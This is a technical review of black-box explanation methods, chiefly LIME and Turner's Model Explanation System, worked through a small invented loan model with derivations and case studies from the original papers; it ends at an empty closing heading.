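# Explaining single predictions by querying a black-box model: Turner's Model Explanation System, LIME and related methods

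## How LIME explains a prediction by querying the model

Some machine learning methods explain a single prediction without looking inside the model. They estimate which parts of the input the prediction depended on, for example when a bank's model flags a loan application as risky or a classifier labels a product review negative. Such a method makes altered copies of the input, submits them to the model, records the outputs, and summarizes the pattern in a short, readable form, such as a few weighted features or a rule. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is probably the best known of these methods. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of its many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025.

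A *black-box model* is a model that the explainer uses only by submitting inputs and reading outputs. Its internals need not be secret. Garreau and von Luxburg point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) that one can sometimes read a model's code and look up every coefficient, and still have no idea how it arrived at a particular answer, because there are too many parameters. A *query* is one submission of an input. The *instance* is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and a *probe* is an input that the method generates to query the model. The method draws probes from a probability distribution called the *probe distribution*.

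Some methods then fit a *surrogate*, a simple model trained on the probes and the black-box model's outputs for them. If the surrogate is linear, each of its coefficients is an *attribution*, a number assigned to a feature as its contribution to the prediction. *Fidelity* is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) defines local fidelity as agreement with the model on the data generated around the instance. A surrogate could have high fidelity by this definition but still match the model poorly on real cases that look different from the probes.

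### A loan model with three features

The methods can be compared on an invented model small enough to check by hand. It takes three yes/no facts about a loan applicant: whether the applicant has no checking account (A), has past payment delays (B), and has another loan outstanding (C). The model outputs 1 ("risky") when A and at least one of B and C are true, and 0 ("not risky") otherwise.

The three facts can combine in eight ways, and the example treats these as equally likely, as if a fair coin were tossed for each fact. The model flags three combinations: A and B only, A and C only, and all three together. The instance is an applicant with A and B but not C, which means no checking account, a record of late payments and no other loan.

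The explainer has no access to the rule and can only submit combinations to the model and read the zeros and ones it returns. Because we know the rule in this toy example, we can check the resulting explanation against the real reason the model flagged this applicant. This is rarely possible with a model that people actually use.

### From a question to an explanation

With any method, someone must first choose which output to explain and which features to use in the explanation. When a classifier has several classes, Ribeiro and colleagues treat each class separately. In their first example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For the loan applicant, the task is to explain in terms of A, B and C why the model output "risky".

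Next the method generates probes and queries the model with them. Eight queries are enough for a complete record of the loan model's behaviour. A review with 200 distinct words has 2^200 possible subsets of words, so the method can only sample them, and the explanation will depend on which sample it takes. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes a different way of building the local model, also argues that a linear surrogate can be only about as good as its probes, and several variants of LIME exist mainly to draw better ones.

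After querying the model, LIME fits a surrogate to the model's outputs. Other methods use the outputs to search for a rule that guarantees the prediction, or for a small change to the input that overturns it. The last stage is to check the explanation against the model's outputs, preferably on inputs that weren't used to produce it. This check is easy to skip because the software draws the bar chart without it.

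### One prediction or the whole model

Explaining one prediction is different from summarising a model, because a feature that usually raises the predicted probability can lower it for a particular input. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) give an example from drug discovery in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They trained a classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. On the other 4,512 compounds, nine out of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be mutagenic raised the predicted probability. Epoxides were among the nine, but in steroids their local effect was just below zero, so their general effect would be the wrong explanation of the model's prediction for a steroid. The local result agrees with a finding toxicologists published in 1983.

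The loan model shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Over all eight combinations, B and C matter equally because swapping them doesn't change the rule. They don't matter equally for this applicant, since removing the payment delays would remove the flag but adding another loan would change nothing.

Baehrens and colleagues anticipated LIME's method as well. They explain a prediction by the gradient of the class probability at the instance, which is how fast the probability rises or falls as each feature increases slightly. Many classifiers return only a label, with no probability to differentiate, so for those they build an imitation. They label points with the classifier, then estimate the class probability at any location from the labels of the points around it, giving nearer points more weight (a Parzen-window estimate). They tune the width of the window so that the imitation disagrees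 with the classifier as rarely as possible. On images of handwritten twos and eights, the imitation and the classifier disagreed on 2% of the test images. Like LIME, this method fits a surrogate to a black-box model's own answers, and they note that one can generate as much training data for it as one likes.

LIME explains the label that the model predicted, whether or not that label is correct. The same is true of every method that explains single predictions by querying the model.

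Baehrens and colleagues concede that where the probability is flat, the gradient is zero and gives no meaningful explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues emphasize this problem because the probability tends to be flat where predictions are confident. They also object that the Parzen imitation has to cover the entire input space and so fits poorly around any particular instance. The gradient would not work at all for the loan model, because the model's features are yes or no and its output jumps between 0 and 1.

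LIME rests on the bet that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may be simple near one instance. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, a position paper that accompanied the method, give the sentence "This is not bad." One can explain why a sentiment model rates it positive without being able to explain the sentiment model. They are frank about the price. A flexible model may use a feature in different ways depending on the other features, so explanations of different instances can contradict each other. And where law or ethics demands an exact account of a decision, they accept that a black box may be unacceptable however good the approximation. (For people who do want a view of the whole model, the 2016 paper adds SP-LIME, a procedure that picks a small, varied set of instances and presents their explanations together.)

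### LIME's algorithm

LIME describes the instance in two ways. The first is the model's input, such as pixel values or word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words). The second is a list of ones and zeros that a person can interpret, where 1 means that a component of the instance is present and 0 means that it is absent. The components are words for a text, patches of similar neighbouring pixels ("superpixels") for an image, and statements such as "this column has the same value as in the instance" for a table.

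The instance itself is therefore always a row of ones. The loan applicant is (1, 1, 1), where the third 1 means "no other loan" because this applicant has none. A probe with a 0 in third place represents an applicant who has another loan.

Ribeiro and colleagues then define the explanation as the solution of an optimisation problem. Write f for the black-box model, x for the instance, g for a candidate surrogate and G for the class of surrogates under consideration. The explanation is

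the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

The first term, L, measures how badly g reproduces f's outputs near x. The second, Ω, measures how complicated g is, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. A more complicated g can match f more closely but is harder to read, so the sum counts both error and complexity. The framework allows any G, but the paper uses only linear models, as has nearly all practice since.

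For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the probes,

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z is a probe in the form the model takes and z′ is the same probe as ones and zeros. The weights come from an exponential kernel,

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance and σ the kernel's width. If D² simply counts the components that differ from the instance and σ is 1, the instance itself has weight 1, a probe with one change has weight 0.37, one with two changes 0.14, and one with three changes 0.05. A wider kernel evens these out, and the choice of width can alter the explanation considerably. The kernel is all that the "local" in LIME's name amounts to, at least in this part of the procedure: probes far from the instance still enter the fit, only with less say.

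The complexity term Ω is zero for a surrogate with at most K non-zero weights and infinite for any other, so K is the maximum number of features in the explanation. Finding the best K features exactly would mean trying every set of K, which is impractical for long texts, so Ribeiro and colleagues use an approximation called K-Lasso. Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and a strong penalty makes most of them exactly zero. As the penalty weakens, features enter the model a few at a time. K-Lasso takes K features from this sequence, drops the penalty, and fits their weights again by least squares.

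Put together, the algorithm is short:

1. Draw N probes as rows of ones and zeros.
2. Translate each probe into the form the model takes and query the model.
3. Compute each probe's weight from its distance to the instance.
4. Choose K features with Lasso and fit their weights by least squares.
5. Return the K weights.

The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on the number of probes, N, and the speed of the model, but not on the size of the original training set. On a 2016 laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees using 5,000 probes, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network.

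Most people who run LIME use its creators' software, which departs from the paper in places. According to the package's documentation, the default surrogate is ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. The package also replaces K-Lasso by default. For explanations of up to six features, it adds features one at a time, and for longer ones it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. Garreau and von Luxburg find that with 5,000 probes, the default ridge penalty makes virtually no difference unless the kernel is very narrow. The change in feature selection seems more likely to matter. Two people who report "a LIME explanation with ten features" may have used different selection procedures, so a careful report gives the settings.

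### Making probes from text, images and tables

For text, a probe is the original with some words missing. An April 2016 blog post by one of the method's authors, titled *LIME*, gives the example "I hate this movie", from which the method makes probes such as "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie". The paper's scheme randomly draws how many words to keep, then which ones. By default, the package deletes every occurrence of a chosen word. If the model is sensitive to word order, the user can have the package treat each position separately and replace the removed word with a placeholder. The method also works with models that use embeddings, because it removes words before computing the embeddings. The package makes 5,000 probes by default.

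For an image, an algorithm first divides the pixels into superpixels, and each probe blanks out a random selection of them. Ribeiro and colleagues paint the blanked superpixels grey. Knab and colleagues mention the average pixel intensity as another common filling. The LIME package uses 1,000 probes for images by default, presumably because each query to a large image model takes longer.

Tables need a different method, because a number in a column can't be absent the way a word can. Garreau and von Luxburg reconstructed what the package does by default with a numerical column. It divides the column into four ranges, each with a quarter of the training data. For every probe it picks one of the ranges at random and draws a value from a bell curve that is cut off at the edges of the range and has the mean and spread of the training data in that range. The binary feature is 1 if the probe's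 value lies in the same range as the instance's. LIME's output for tables therefore gives a range, such as "feature 3 between 1.5 and 7.8", and not just "feature 3". For a column of categories, the package draws values at their frequencies in the training data, and the binary feature is 1 if the category matches the instance's.

By default, the LIME package spreads its probes for tabular data across the data's whole range, and only the kernel's weights give more influence to the probes near the instance. The package also draws each column independently, so columns that move together in the real data, such as income and loan size, vary separately in the probes. LIME therefore queries the model on combinations that may never occur.

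### The loan example under LIME

Eight combinations are few enough to use all of them as probes. Suppose they have equal weights, as they nearly do when the kernel is very wide, and K is 3, so all three features are kept. The fit is then ordinary least squares on eight points. Each feature matches the applicant in exactly half of the probes, and the other two features are equally mixed in both halves, so their influence cancels. Each coefficient is therefore the model's average output when the feature matches the applicant minus its average output when it doesn't.

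The model flags three of the four probes without a checking account, an average of 0.75, and none of the four with one, so the coefficient for A is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. It flags two of the four probes with payment delays and one of the four without, so the coefficient for B is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. It flags one of the four probes with no other loan and two of the four with another loan, so the coefficient for "no other loan" is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25.

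This is a special case of a result by Garreau and von Luxburg, who prove that as the number of probes grows, LIME's coefficients for tables converge to values given by an exact formula. With equal weights and p possible ranges per feature, a feature's coefficient is p/(p − 1) times the difference between the model's average answer when the feature matches the instance and its average answer overall. With two values per feature, the factor is 2. The model flags three applicants in eight, an overall average of 0.375, so A gets 2 × (0.75 − 0.375) = 0.75, as before.

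The intercept is zero here, so the surrogate's value for any applicant is the sum of the coefficients that apply. The first row is the applicant.

| No checking account (A) | Payment delays (B) | Another loan (C) | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 0.75 |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 0.75 |
| yes | no | no | 0 | 0.50 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | 0.25 |
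| no | yes | no | 0 | 0.00 |
| no | no | yes | 0 | 0.00 |
| no | no | no | 0 | −0.25 |

The surrogate fits well by the usual standards. It accounts for 73% of the variation in the model's answers (this is R², which the package returns with an explanation), and any cut-off between 0.5 and 0.75 on its output would reproduce all eight answers. The ranking is also sensible, because it puts A first and the rule requires A.

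Interpreting the individual coefficients is riskier. The blog post illustrates their intended use with a random forest that gives a newsgroup message a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism. LIME assigns 0.14 to the word "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both from the message's header. Removing both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the post reports that it does.

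The same subtraction fails for the loan applicant. According to the coefficients, removing the payment delays should lower the output by 0.25, but the output drops from 1 to 0. Adding another loan should raise the output by 0.25, but the output doesn't change. Both coefficients are correct as averages over the eight probes, but neither describes what would happen to this applicant. An applicant who relied on the explanation would conclude that the late payments mattered little, even though the model would not have flagged the application without them.

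A small K can also make this explanation incomplete. If K were 2, LIME would keep A and either B or "no other loan", because the coefficients of those last two are the same size. Which one the applicant saw would depend on how the software broke the tie.

### The caveats of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated part of this and give two warnings. One is that the representation can't express some behaviour, because it only records which components are present or absent. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Every patch of the picture is sepia, so no selection of patches can express the reason for the label. A user would still get an explanation, with some patches marked as important.

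The other is that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the instance. The loan rule is one example, because the effect of B depends on A and C, which a sum of separate contributions cannot express. Another is a neural network that rates the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. The position paper shows LIME's explanation of this rating, in which both "not" and "bad" receive positive weights. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that only the two words together produce the rating. A reader who saw only the bar chart could reasonably conclude that "bad" makes the rating more positive on its own.

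Their remedy is to measure how well the surrogate fits the probes and either show the user that number or use it to choose between kinds of surrogate. This is sensible, but the loan example suggests its limits, since an R² of 0.73 and a perfect cut-off would reassure most people. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), the first mathematical analysis of LIME, proves in a simplified setting that the surrogate's error at the instance generally stays above zero, so too few probes aren't the only cause of the misfit. One response is to replace the linear surrogate with something more flexible, as the neural decision trees of 2026 attempt to do. But a more flexible surrogate is also harder to read, and the purpose of Ω was to control that trade-off.

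### The 2016 faithfulness test

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models simple enough for the right answer to be known. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and on 1,600 from each set they trained a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They limited both models to at most ten words for any single review. They therefore knew exactly which words each model had used for each set's remaining 400 reviews, and could count how many of those words an explanation of up to ten words recovered. They also ran trials with people to test whether the explanations are useful.

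With 15,000 probes per explanation, LIME recovered more than 90% of the true words for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews. It was compared with three other methods. The first, following Baehrens and colleagues, uses the gradient of a Parzen-window imitation of the model. The second greedily removes the word that contributes most until the prediction changes or ten words are gone. The third picks ten words at random. The Parzen gradients recovered few of the true words, probably because the imitation was poor with so many features. Greedy removal did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression and much worse on decision trees.

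Ribeiro and colleagues explain that last result by observing that, in a tree, changing one feature at a time often has no effect on the prediction. The same happens in the loan model. Take an applicant with A, B and C all true. Removing B changes nothing, because C still holds, and removing C changes nothing, because B does. Greedy removal would take out A, which makes the flag disappear, and stop with A as the whole explanation. LIME changes several features at once, so some of its probes lack both B and C, and both features get a non-zero weight. This advantage of fitting a surrogate to random probes doesn't depend on the details of the experiment.

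The 90% figure is weaker evidence than the word "faithful" suggests. Recall measures only whether the right words appear in the explanation, not whether their weights or signs are right. Wrong words that fill the remaining places when the model used fewer than ten don't lower the score. LIME would score 100% on the loan model because its explanation includes all three features in the rule, but the explanation would still mislead the applicant about the payment delays. The test also covers only models that hardly need explaining. Applying the result to a large neural network is an extrapolation, and a network that used hundreds of words at once would have no ten-word answer to recover.

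Garreau and von Luxburg's theory, which covers tabular data but not text, supports half of the claim and qualifies the other half. With enough probes, a feature that the model ignores gets a weight of zero, and if the model is linear, the weights are proportional to its coefficients. For models that divide the input space into boxes, as decision trees do, they find artefacts in the weights that may mislead a reader, even when the tree is simple enough to draw on a page. The weights can also change from one run to the next when there are few probes. A single LIME chart is therefore weak evidence of the size of any one feature's effect, and somewhat better evidence of which features the model uses.

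## Turner's Model Explanation System

A model that detects card fraud raises some false alarms, so a human analyst usually reviews each alert before anyone acts on it. *A Model Explanation System* (Turner, 2016) describes analysts who insist on knowing why an alert occurred, because they find it hard to proceed without an explanation. Turner, who worked at the defence company Northrop Grumman, designed the Model Explanation System (MES) for them. MES returns one statement that is true of the case, whereas LIME returns a set of weights. For a fraud alert, the statement might be that the customer made two purchases in person in the USA and then spent $1,700 in another country.

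Other researchers have worked with fraud teams on the same problem. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes a method that shows analysts at a large Dutch bank similar past cases to help them judge whether to trust an alert. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (2018) describes two dashboards for a fraud team. One shows each feature's contribution, and the other shows a set of rules and indicates how faithfully they follow the model.

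Turner gives accuracy top priority. A bank could replace its model with a small decision tree that anyone can read, but the tree might miss more fraud. MES does not change the model and only queries it. Turner also argues that explaining one case is much easier than explaining a whole model, and that a method should take advantage of this.

### The score S

In MES, an explanation E is a statement that is either true or false of any input, such as "the amount is at least $1,700". Someone decides in advance which statements are simple enough to count as explanations, and Turner uses no other measure of simplicity. These statements always include a "null explanation", which is true of every input and so explains nothing.

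Write f for the model, which outputs 1 for an alert and 0 otherwise. To explain an alert, MES considers only the statements that are true of the instance and picks the one with the highest score

S(E) = P(E | f = 1) − P(E | f = 0).

The first term is the share of flagged probes for which E is true, and the second is the same share for unflagged probes. If E is true for 90% of flagged probes and 10% of unflagged ones, its score is 0.8. An explanation that matched the model's decisions exactly would score 1. The null explanation scores 0 because it is true for every probe, and since it is always available, the winning score is never below 0.

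Turner's 2015 workshop paper sets out axioms for a sensible explanation system. He presents S as one measure that satisfies them and is convenient to compute, so other measures may satisfy them too.

If someone used E to predict the model's answer, P(E | f = 1) would be the true-positive rate, the share of alerts for which E holds, and P(E | f = 0) would be the false-positive rate. S is the first rate minus the second, which medical statisticians call Youden's J and use to rate diagnostic tests. S also determines how often E would predict the model's answer correctly on a sample with equal numbers of alerts and non-alerts, which is in a share (1 + S)/2 of cases. A score of 0.8 therefore means 90% correct on such a sample, and a score of 0 means 50%, no better than chance.

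The score is also proportional to the covariance of E and f, a standard measure of how far two quantities vary together. Let q be the share of all probes that the model flags. By definition,

Cov(E, f) = P(E and f = 1) − q · P(E).

The first term equals q · P(E | f = 1). Splitting the probes into flagged and unflagged ones gives P(E) = q · P(E | f = 1) + (1 − q) · P(E | f = 0). Substituting both leaves

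Cov(E, f) = q(1 − q) · S(E).

The factor q(1 − q) depends on the model and the probe distribution but is the same for every statement, so ranking statements by S gives the same order as ranking them by their covariance with the model's answer.

MES can also explain negative predictions by swapping the roles of 0 and 1. This changes the sign of every score, so MES cannot use the same statement to explain both an alert and the absence of one, unless it is the null explanation.

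### The loan example under MES

The loan model uses three conditions: no checking account (A), past payment delays (B) and another loan (C). It flags three of the eight possible combinations: A and B only, A and C only, and all three. This applicant meets A and B but not C. If the list of explanations allows "and", seven statements besides the null explanation are true of the applicant.

| Statement | Share of the 3 flagged combinations | Share of the 5 others | S |
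|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/3 | 1/5 | 0.80 |
| A and B | 2/3 | 0/5 | 0.67 |
| A, B and not C | 1/3 | 0/5 | 0.33 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/5 | 0.27 |
| A and not C | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.13 |
| B and not C | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.13 |
| not C | 1/3 | 3/5 | −0.27 |

MES reports A, meaning that the model flagged this applicant because the applicant has no checking account. This is correct in that the model never flags anyone who has one. But A doesn't guarantee a flag, since the model doesn't flag applicants with no checking account, no payment delays and no other loan. "A and B" does guarantee a flag, but it scores lower because it misses the flagged combination of A and C, which is irrelevant to this applicant.

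The applicant therefore learns nothing about the payment delays, although the model would not have flagged the application without them. LIME gave them a small positive weight. The other two flagged combinations get the same explanation, because both include A and no single feature or combination of features joined by "and" scores higher. Only an explanation that also uses "or" can score higher than A. "A and at least one of B and C" is the model's own rule, so it scores 1, and MES would choose it if it were on the list.

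The single-feature scores are closely related to LIME's weights. With all eight combinations weighted equally, LIME gave A 0.75, B 0.25 and "no other loan" −0.25. Multiplying each weight by 16/15 gives the MES score, S, because both methods start from the same covariance between the feature and the model's answer. LIME divides it by the variance of the feature (1/4 here), and S divides it by the variance of the model's answer (15/64). The two methods rank the features identically in this example but differ in how much of the ranking they show.

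The result is less helpful for the applicant with A alone, whom the model does not flag. The best statement about unflagged applicants, "has a checking account", is false for this applicant. Among single features, "no payment delays" and "no other loan" tie at 0.27, and MES would report one of them. But the model passed the applicant because both were true. The combined statement scores 0.4, so MES would report it instead if the list allowed statements joined by "and".

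### A high score when alerts are rare

S treats flagged and unflagged inputs separately, so it doesn't depend on how common alerts are. This keeps thousands of ordinary transactions from outweighing a handful of alerts. It also means that most of the cases where a high-scoring statement is true can be ones the model did not flag.

Suppose the model flags one transaction in 1,000, and a statement holds for 90% of the alerts and 10% of the other transactions. Its score is 0.8. In a million transactions, the statement holds for 900 alerts and 99,900 other transactions, so fewer than 1% of the transactions it describes are alerts. An analyst who had seen a few of the unflagged ones might fairly ask why the model flagged a particular alert and not them. A statement that held for 30% of the alerts and no other transactions would give the analyst an answer, but it would score only 0.3.

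This follows from what S measures and isn't an error in the method. S is high when a statement separates alerts as a group from everything else. But an analyst may prefer a statement that practically guarantees an alert, even if it fits only a few alerts. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin later designed Anchors, which searches for high-precision rules of this kind.

### How MES finds the best statement

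Scoring every statement again for each alert would be slow, so Turner does most of the computation once, before there are any alerts to explain, and stores the results in a table.

The statements have the form "gᵢ(x) is at most a", where g₁ to g_M are predefined functions of the input and the threshold a can be any number. In the simplest case, each function is a single feature, which gives statements such as "the loan lasts at most 22 months". Adding the negative of each feature as another function gives the "at least" statements.

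Algorithm 1 prepares the table:

1. Calculate the number of samples, n, from the accuracy wanted.
2. Draw n probes that the model labels 1 and n that it labels 0.
3. For each function gᵢ and each threshold a, find the share of the flagged probes with gᵢ at most a, and the same share for the unflagged probes. As a rises, these shares trace out two curves called empirical distribution functions.
4. Subtract the unflagged curve from the flagged one. The difference at a is the estimated score of the statement "gᵢ(x) is at most a".
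5. Scan from the highest threshold down, and record for every value z the best threshold at or above z.

To explain an instance x, Algorithm 2 computes gᵢ(x) for each function and looks up the best threshold at or above that value and its score. It returns the function and threshold with the highest score. Using only thresholds at or above gᵢ(x) ensures that the statement is true of x.

In the loan example, let g = −A, so g is −1 for an applicant without a checking account and 0 for one with an account. At the threshold −1, the flagged curve is at 1 and the unflagged curve is at 0.2, so the score is 0.8. At the threshold 0, both curves are at 1, so the score is 0. Our applicant has g = −1, and the lookup returns the threshold −1, which means "no checking account". For an applicant with an account, only thresholds of 0 or more are available, so the lookup returns a statement that is true of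 everyone.

Turner illustrates the effect of the lookup on thresholds with a classifier that has two numerical features. For one input, MES returns "the second feature is at most 0.25", and for another, "the second feature is at most 0.5". Both statements are true of the first input, so the 0.25 threshold must have the higher score. The other input's second feature must therefore be above 0.25, and MES returns the highest-scoring statement that is true of that input.

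After preparation, explaining another alert takes M lookups and no queries to the model. LIME needs a new set of queries for each instance, 5,000 by default.

### The number of samples

How many probes does the table need? Turner gives the formula

n = 8 log(4M/δ) / ε², rounded up,

where log is the natural logarithm. With this many samples from each class, the score of the chosen statement is within ε of the best available score, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

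The paper leaves out the proof, but the formula follows from a standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It states that the chance that an empirical distribution function from n samples differs from the true one by more than t at any point is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). MES estimates two curves for each of M functions, so the chance that any of them differs from its true curve by more than t is at most 4M exp(−2nt²). If none does, every estimated score is within 2t of the true score. The statement with the highest estimated score can then be worse than the best one by at most 4t, because its score may be overestimated by 2t and the best statement's underestimated by 2t. Setting 4t = ε and the bound equal to δ, then solving for n, gives Turner's formula.

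This argument covers every threshold at once, so the guarantee holds for all instances explained from the table. The LIME paper gives no comparable guarantee for its choice of the number of probes.

Turner uses ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.05 and reports n = 129,099. He doesn't state M, but his face recognition example has 150 features, and counting each in both directions would make M 300. The formula then gives 12,800 × log(24,000) = 129,098.4, which rounds up to the n he reports.

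The required number of samples grows slowly with the number of candidates because M appears inside the logarithm. A list 1,000 times as long would raise n from 129,099 to about 217,500. Greater accuracy requires many more samples because ε is squared. Tightening ε from 0.025 to 0.01 would take about 807,000 samples from each class.

Getting the samples may be the harder part. Turner's algorithm needs n probes from each class but doesn't specify how to obtain them. The simplest way is to draw probes, query the model and sort them by predicted class. If the model flags half of them, about 258,000 queries are enough. If it flags one in 1,000, as a fraud model might, collecting 129,099 flagged probes takes about 129 million queries, or a day and a half at a millisecond each. LIME could explain some 25,800 predictions with the same number of queries.

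MES runs these queries once and reuses the results for all predictions, so a bank with many alerts could still need fewer queries overall. It would have to run them again whenever it retrained the model. If the bank wanted its queries to resemble real traffic, it could also take many of the alerts from its own records, which already include the model's outputs.

### Extended MES

Some models depend on many features at once. For example, no single pixel identifies a face, but a weighted sum of pixels might. Turner's 2016 paper adds a version called extended MES, which uses statements of the form "the weighted sum of the features is at most a". Extended MES learns both the weights and the threshold a.

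Maximising S over the weights directly is difficult because an optimiser has no slope to follow. A small change in the weights either moves no probe across the threshold, leaving S the same, or moves some across, making S jump.

Turner treats the search as an ordinary classification problem. On a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged probes, a statement's error rate as a predictor of the model's answer is (1 − S)/2, so maximising S minimises the error rate. The usual way to fit a classifier is to replace the count of errors with a smooth or nearly smooth penalty that grows as a probe moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary. This penalty is called a *convex surrogate loss* and is unrelated to a surrogate model like LIME's. One such penalty, the hinge loss, gives a linear support vector machine (SVM), and another gives logistic regression. Standard machine-learning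 packages include both methods.

The statement also has to be true of the instance. Turner could have imposed this as a strict constraint, but he takes what he calls the "poor man's" approach so that he can use existing software. He gives the instance a weight of 1 − γ and all the other probes together a weight of γ, where γ is less than 0.5. Getting the instance wrong then adds more to the weighted error count than getting every other probe wrong, so the statement that minimises the count must be true of the instance.

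Algorithm 3 applies this to a set of inputs. It picks one at random, fits the classifier with the extra weight on that input, and saves the fitted weights. Then it removes every input that the classifier gets right and repeats with the rest until none are left. The weighted sums defined by the saved weights become the functions g₁ to g_M, and Algorithms 1 and 2 choose among them as before.

The sample bound carries over only in part. If Algorithm 1 uses fresh probes, it chooses a saved sum within ε of the best one saved, but the best possible weighted sum may not be on the list. Turner cites a theorem that fitting with a convex surrogate loss leads to the lowest possible error as the sample grows, but the theorem is about classifiers that can take any form. Among linear classifiers, the weights that minimize the surrogate loss may not be the ones that make the fewest errors.

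Extended MES is also much closer to LIME than the original MES is. Extended MES and LIME both fit a linear model to the black-box model's outputs and show the user the linear model's weights. LIME gives more influence to all the probes near the instance, while extended MES does so only for the instance itself.

### The face example

Turner tests extended MES on a demonstration that comes with scikit-learn, a machine-learning package. In it, an SVM trained on 966 photographs of 50 by 37 pixels recognises seven political figures. Principal component analysis first reduces each photograph's 1,850 pixel values to 150 numbers. To explain why the SVM recognised a certain person, Turner treats it as a yes/no model that outputs 1 for that person and 0 for anyone else. He draws his probes from a 150-dimensional bell curve, so they are artificial faces.

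The paper's example is a photograph of Colin Powell that the SVM identified correctly. The explanation uses an image as a template. Multiplying the photograph by the template, pixel by pixel, gives a picture in which white areas count towards "Powell" and black areas count against. The accompanying statement is that this picture has a net white balance above 0.5%, and for this photograph the balance is 1.6%. The explanation's score is 0.865, so it would predict the SVM's answer about 93% of the time on an equal mix of probes.

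According to Turner, the template shows that the SVM relies on dark shading on the left side of Powell's chin and below his left eye, and on the dark pixels around his nostrils and smile lines. The light comes from Powell's right in many of the training photographs. If Turner's reading is correct, the SVM has partly learned how photographers lit Powell. Turner calls this use of MES model criticism, and it helps a model's developers rather than analysts.

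However, this reading depends on Turner's judgment. He marks the important areas in red for the reader, and someone else might have picked different ones. He also subtracts enough of the template from the photograph to make the statement false, but he doesn't report whether the SVM still recognises Powell in the altered picture. That would have tested the explanation directly. The earlier workshop paper discussed an error by the same kind of classifier, which had identified Hugo Chávez as George W. Bush.

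### The German credit example

The second example uses the German credit data, a standard benchmark of loan applicants. This report's loan model takes its three features from that example. Turner compared several kinds of model, including SVMs and decision trees, and chose the one that predicted best, a logistic regression with a penalty that removes weak features from the 48 available. He used the training data for the probes and allowed only statements about single features.

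Four statements were enough to explain the whole test set:

| Statement | S |
|---|---|
| No checking account | 0.491 |
| Past payment delays or worse | 0.275 |
| Other loans already outstanding | 0.256 |
| Loan duration under 22 months | 0.244 |

Credit history and checking account status provided the explanations for 99% of the cases. Loan duration accounted for the remaining 1%, all people who otherwise looked low-risk.

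Since logistic regression is readable, Turner could compare the explanations with the model. When he strengthened the penalty, the last two features left in the model were credit history and checking account, the same two that dominate the explanations. This is mild evidence that MES finds the features that matter most to the model. But a model restricted to those two features disagreed with the best model on 22.4% of the test cases, so the other features evidently affect many decisions even though they hardly ever appear in the explanations.

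The scores are also low. On an equal mix of flagged and unflagged applicants, "no checking account" would predict the model's answer about 75% of the time, and the loan duration statement only 62%. The lower three scores are close together. With only 1,000 applicants in the data, the standard error of a score is about 0.03, so a different sample could easily reorder them.

*South German Credit* (2019), the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected version of the data, carries a warning that the widely used file has "severe errors in the coding information". Category names such as "no checking account" may therefore be wrong, so Turner's statements can't be relied on as facts about German borrowers.

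Turner is puzzled that the model treats shorter loans as riskier. Wrong category names can't explain this, because duration is a number of months. The outcome may have been coded the wrong way round. The standard file uses 1 for good credit and 2 for bad, so a model that outputs 1 for the first class would flag the safe applicants. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't describe how Turner coded the outcome. If it is right, MES described the model's outputs correctly, and the puzzling explanation resulted from a mistake in the set-up.

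### How MES differs from LIME

MES needs only the model's label, 0 or 1. LIME can also run on labels, as it did in the loan example, but it was designed for probabilities. With labels alone, nearly all the probes close to the instance may get the same answer, which leaves LIME little variation to fit. MES always has flagged and unflagged probes to compare, because it collects equal numbers of both.

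An analyst can also read one statement faster than a chart and check it against the transaction record, but the statement leaves out the other features.

LIME is also more local than MES, because the instance being explained determines the weight of every probe. In MES, the instance only determines which statements are available, and each statement has the same score for all instances. MES in effect ranks all the statements once, over the entire probe distribution, and gives each instance the highest-ranked statement that is true of it. This is why four statements could explain a whole test set, and why any change to the probe distribution can change every explanation.

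Turner wants to explain individual cases and not "how the model works in general", but MES scores explanations over all cases, so it risks giving the wrong reason for a single prediction. In Baehrens and colleagues' model, for example, epoxides usually raised the predicted probability of mutations, but not in steroids. If the model flagged a steroid containing an epoxide for some other reason, MES could still report "contains an epoxide", because the statement is true of that compound and scores well over all compounds.

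### Gaps in the evidence

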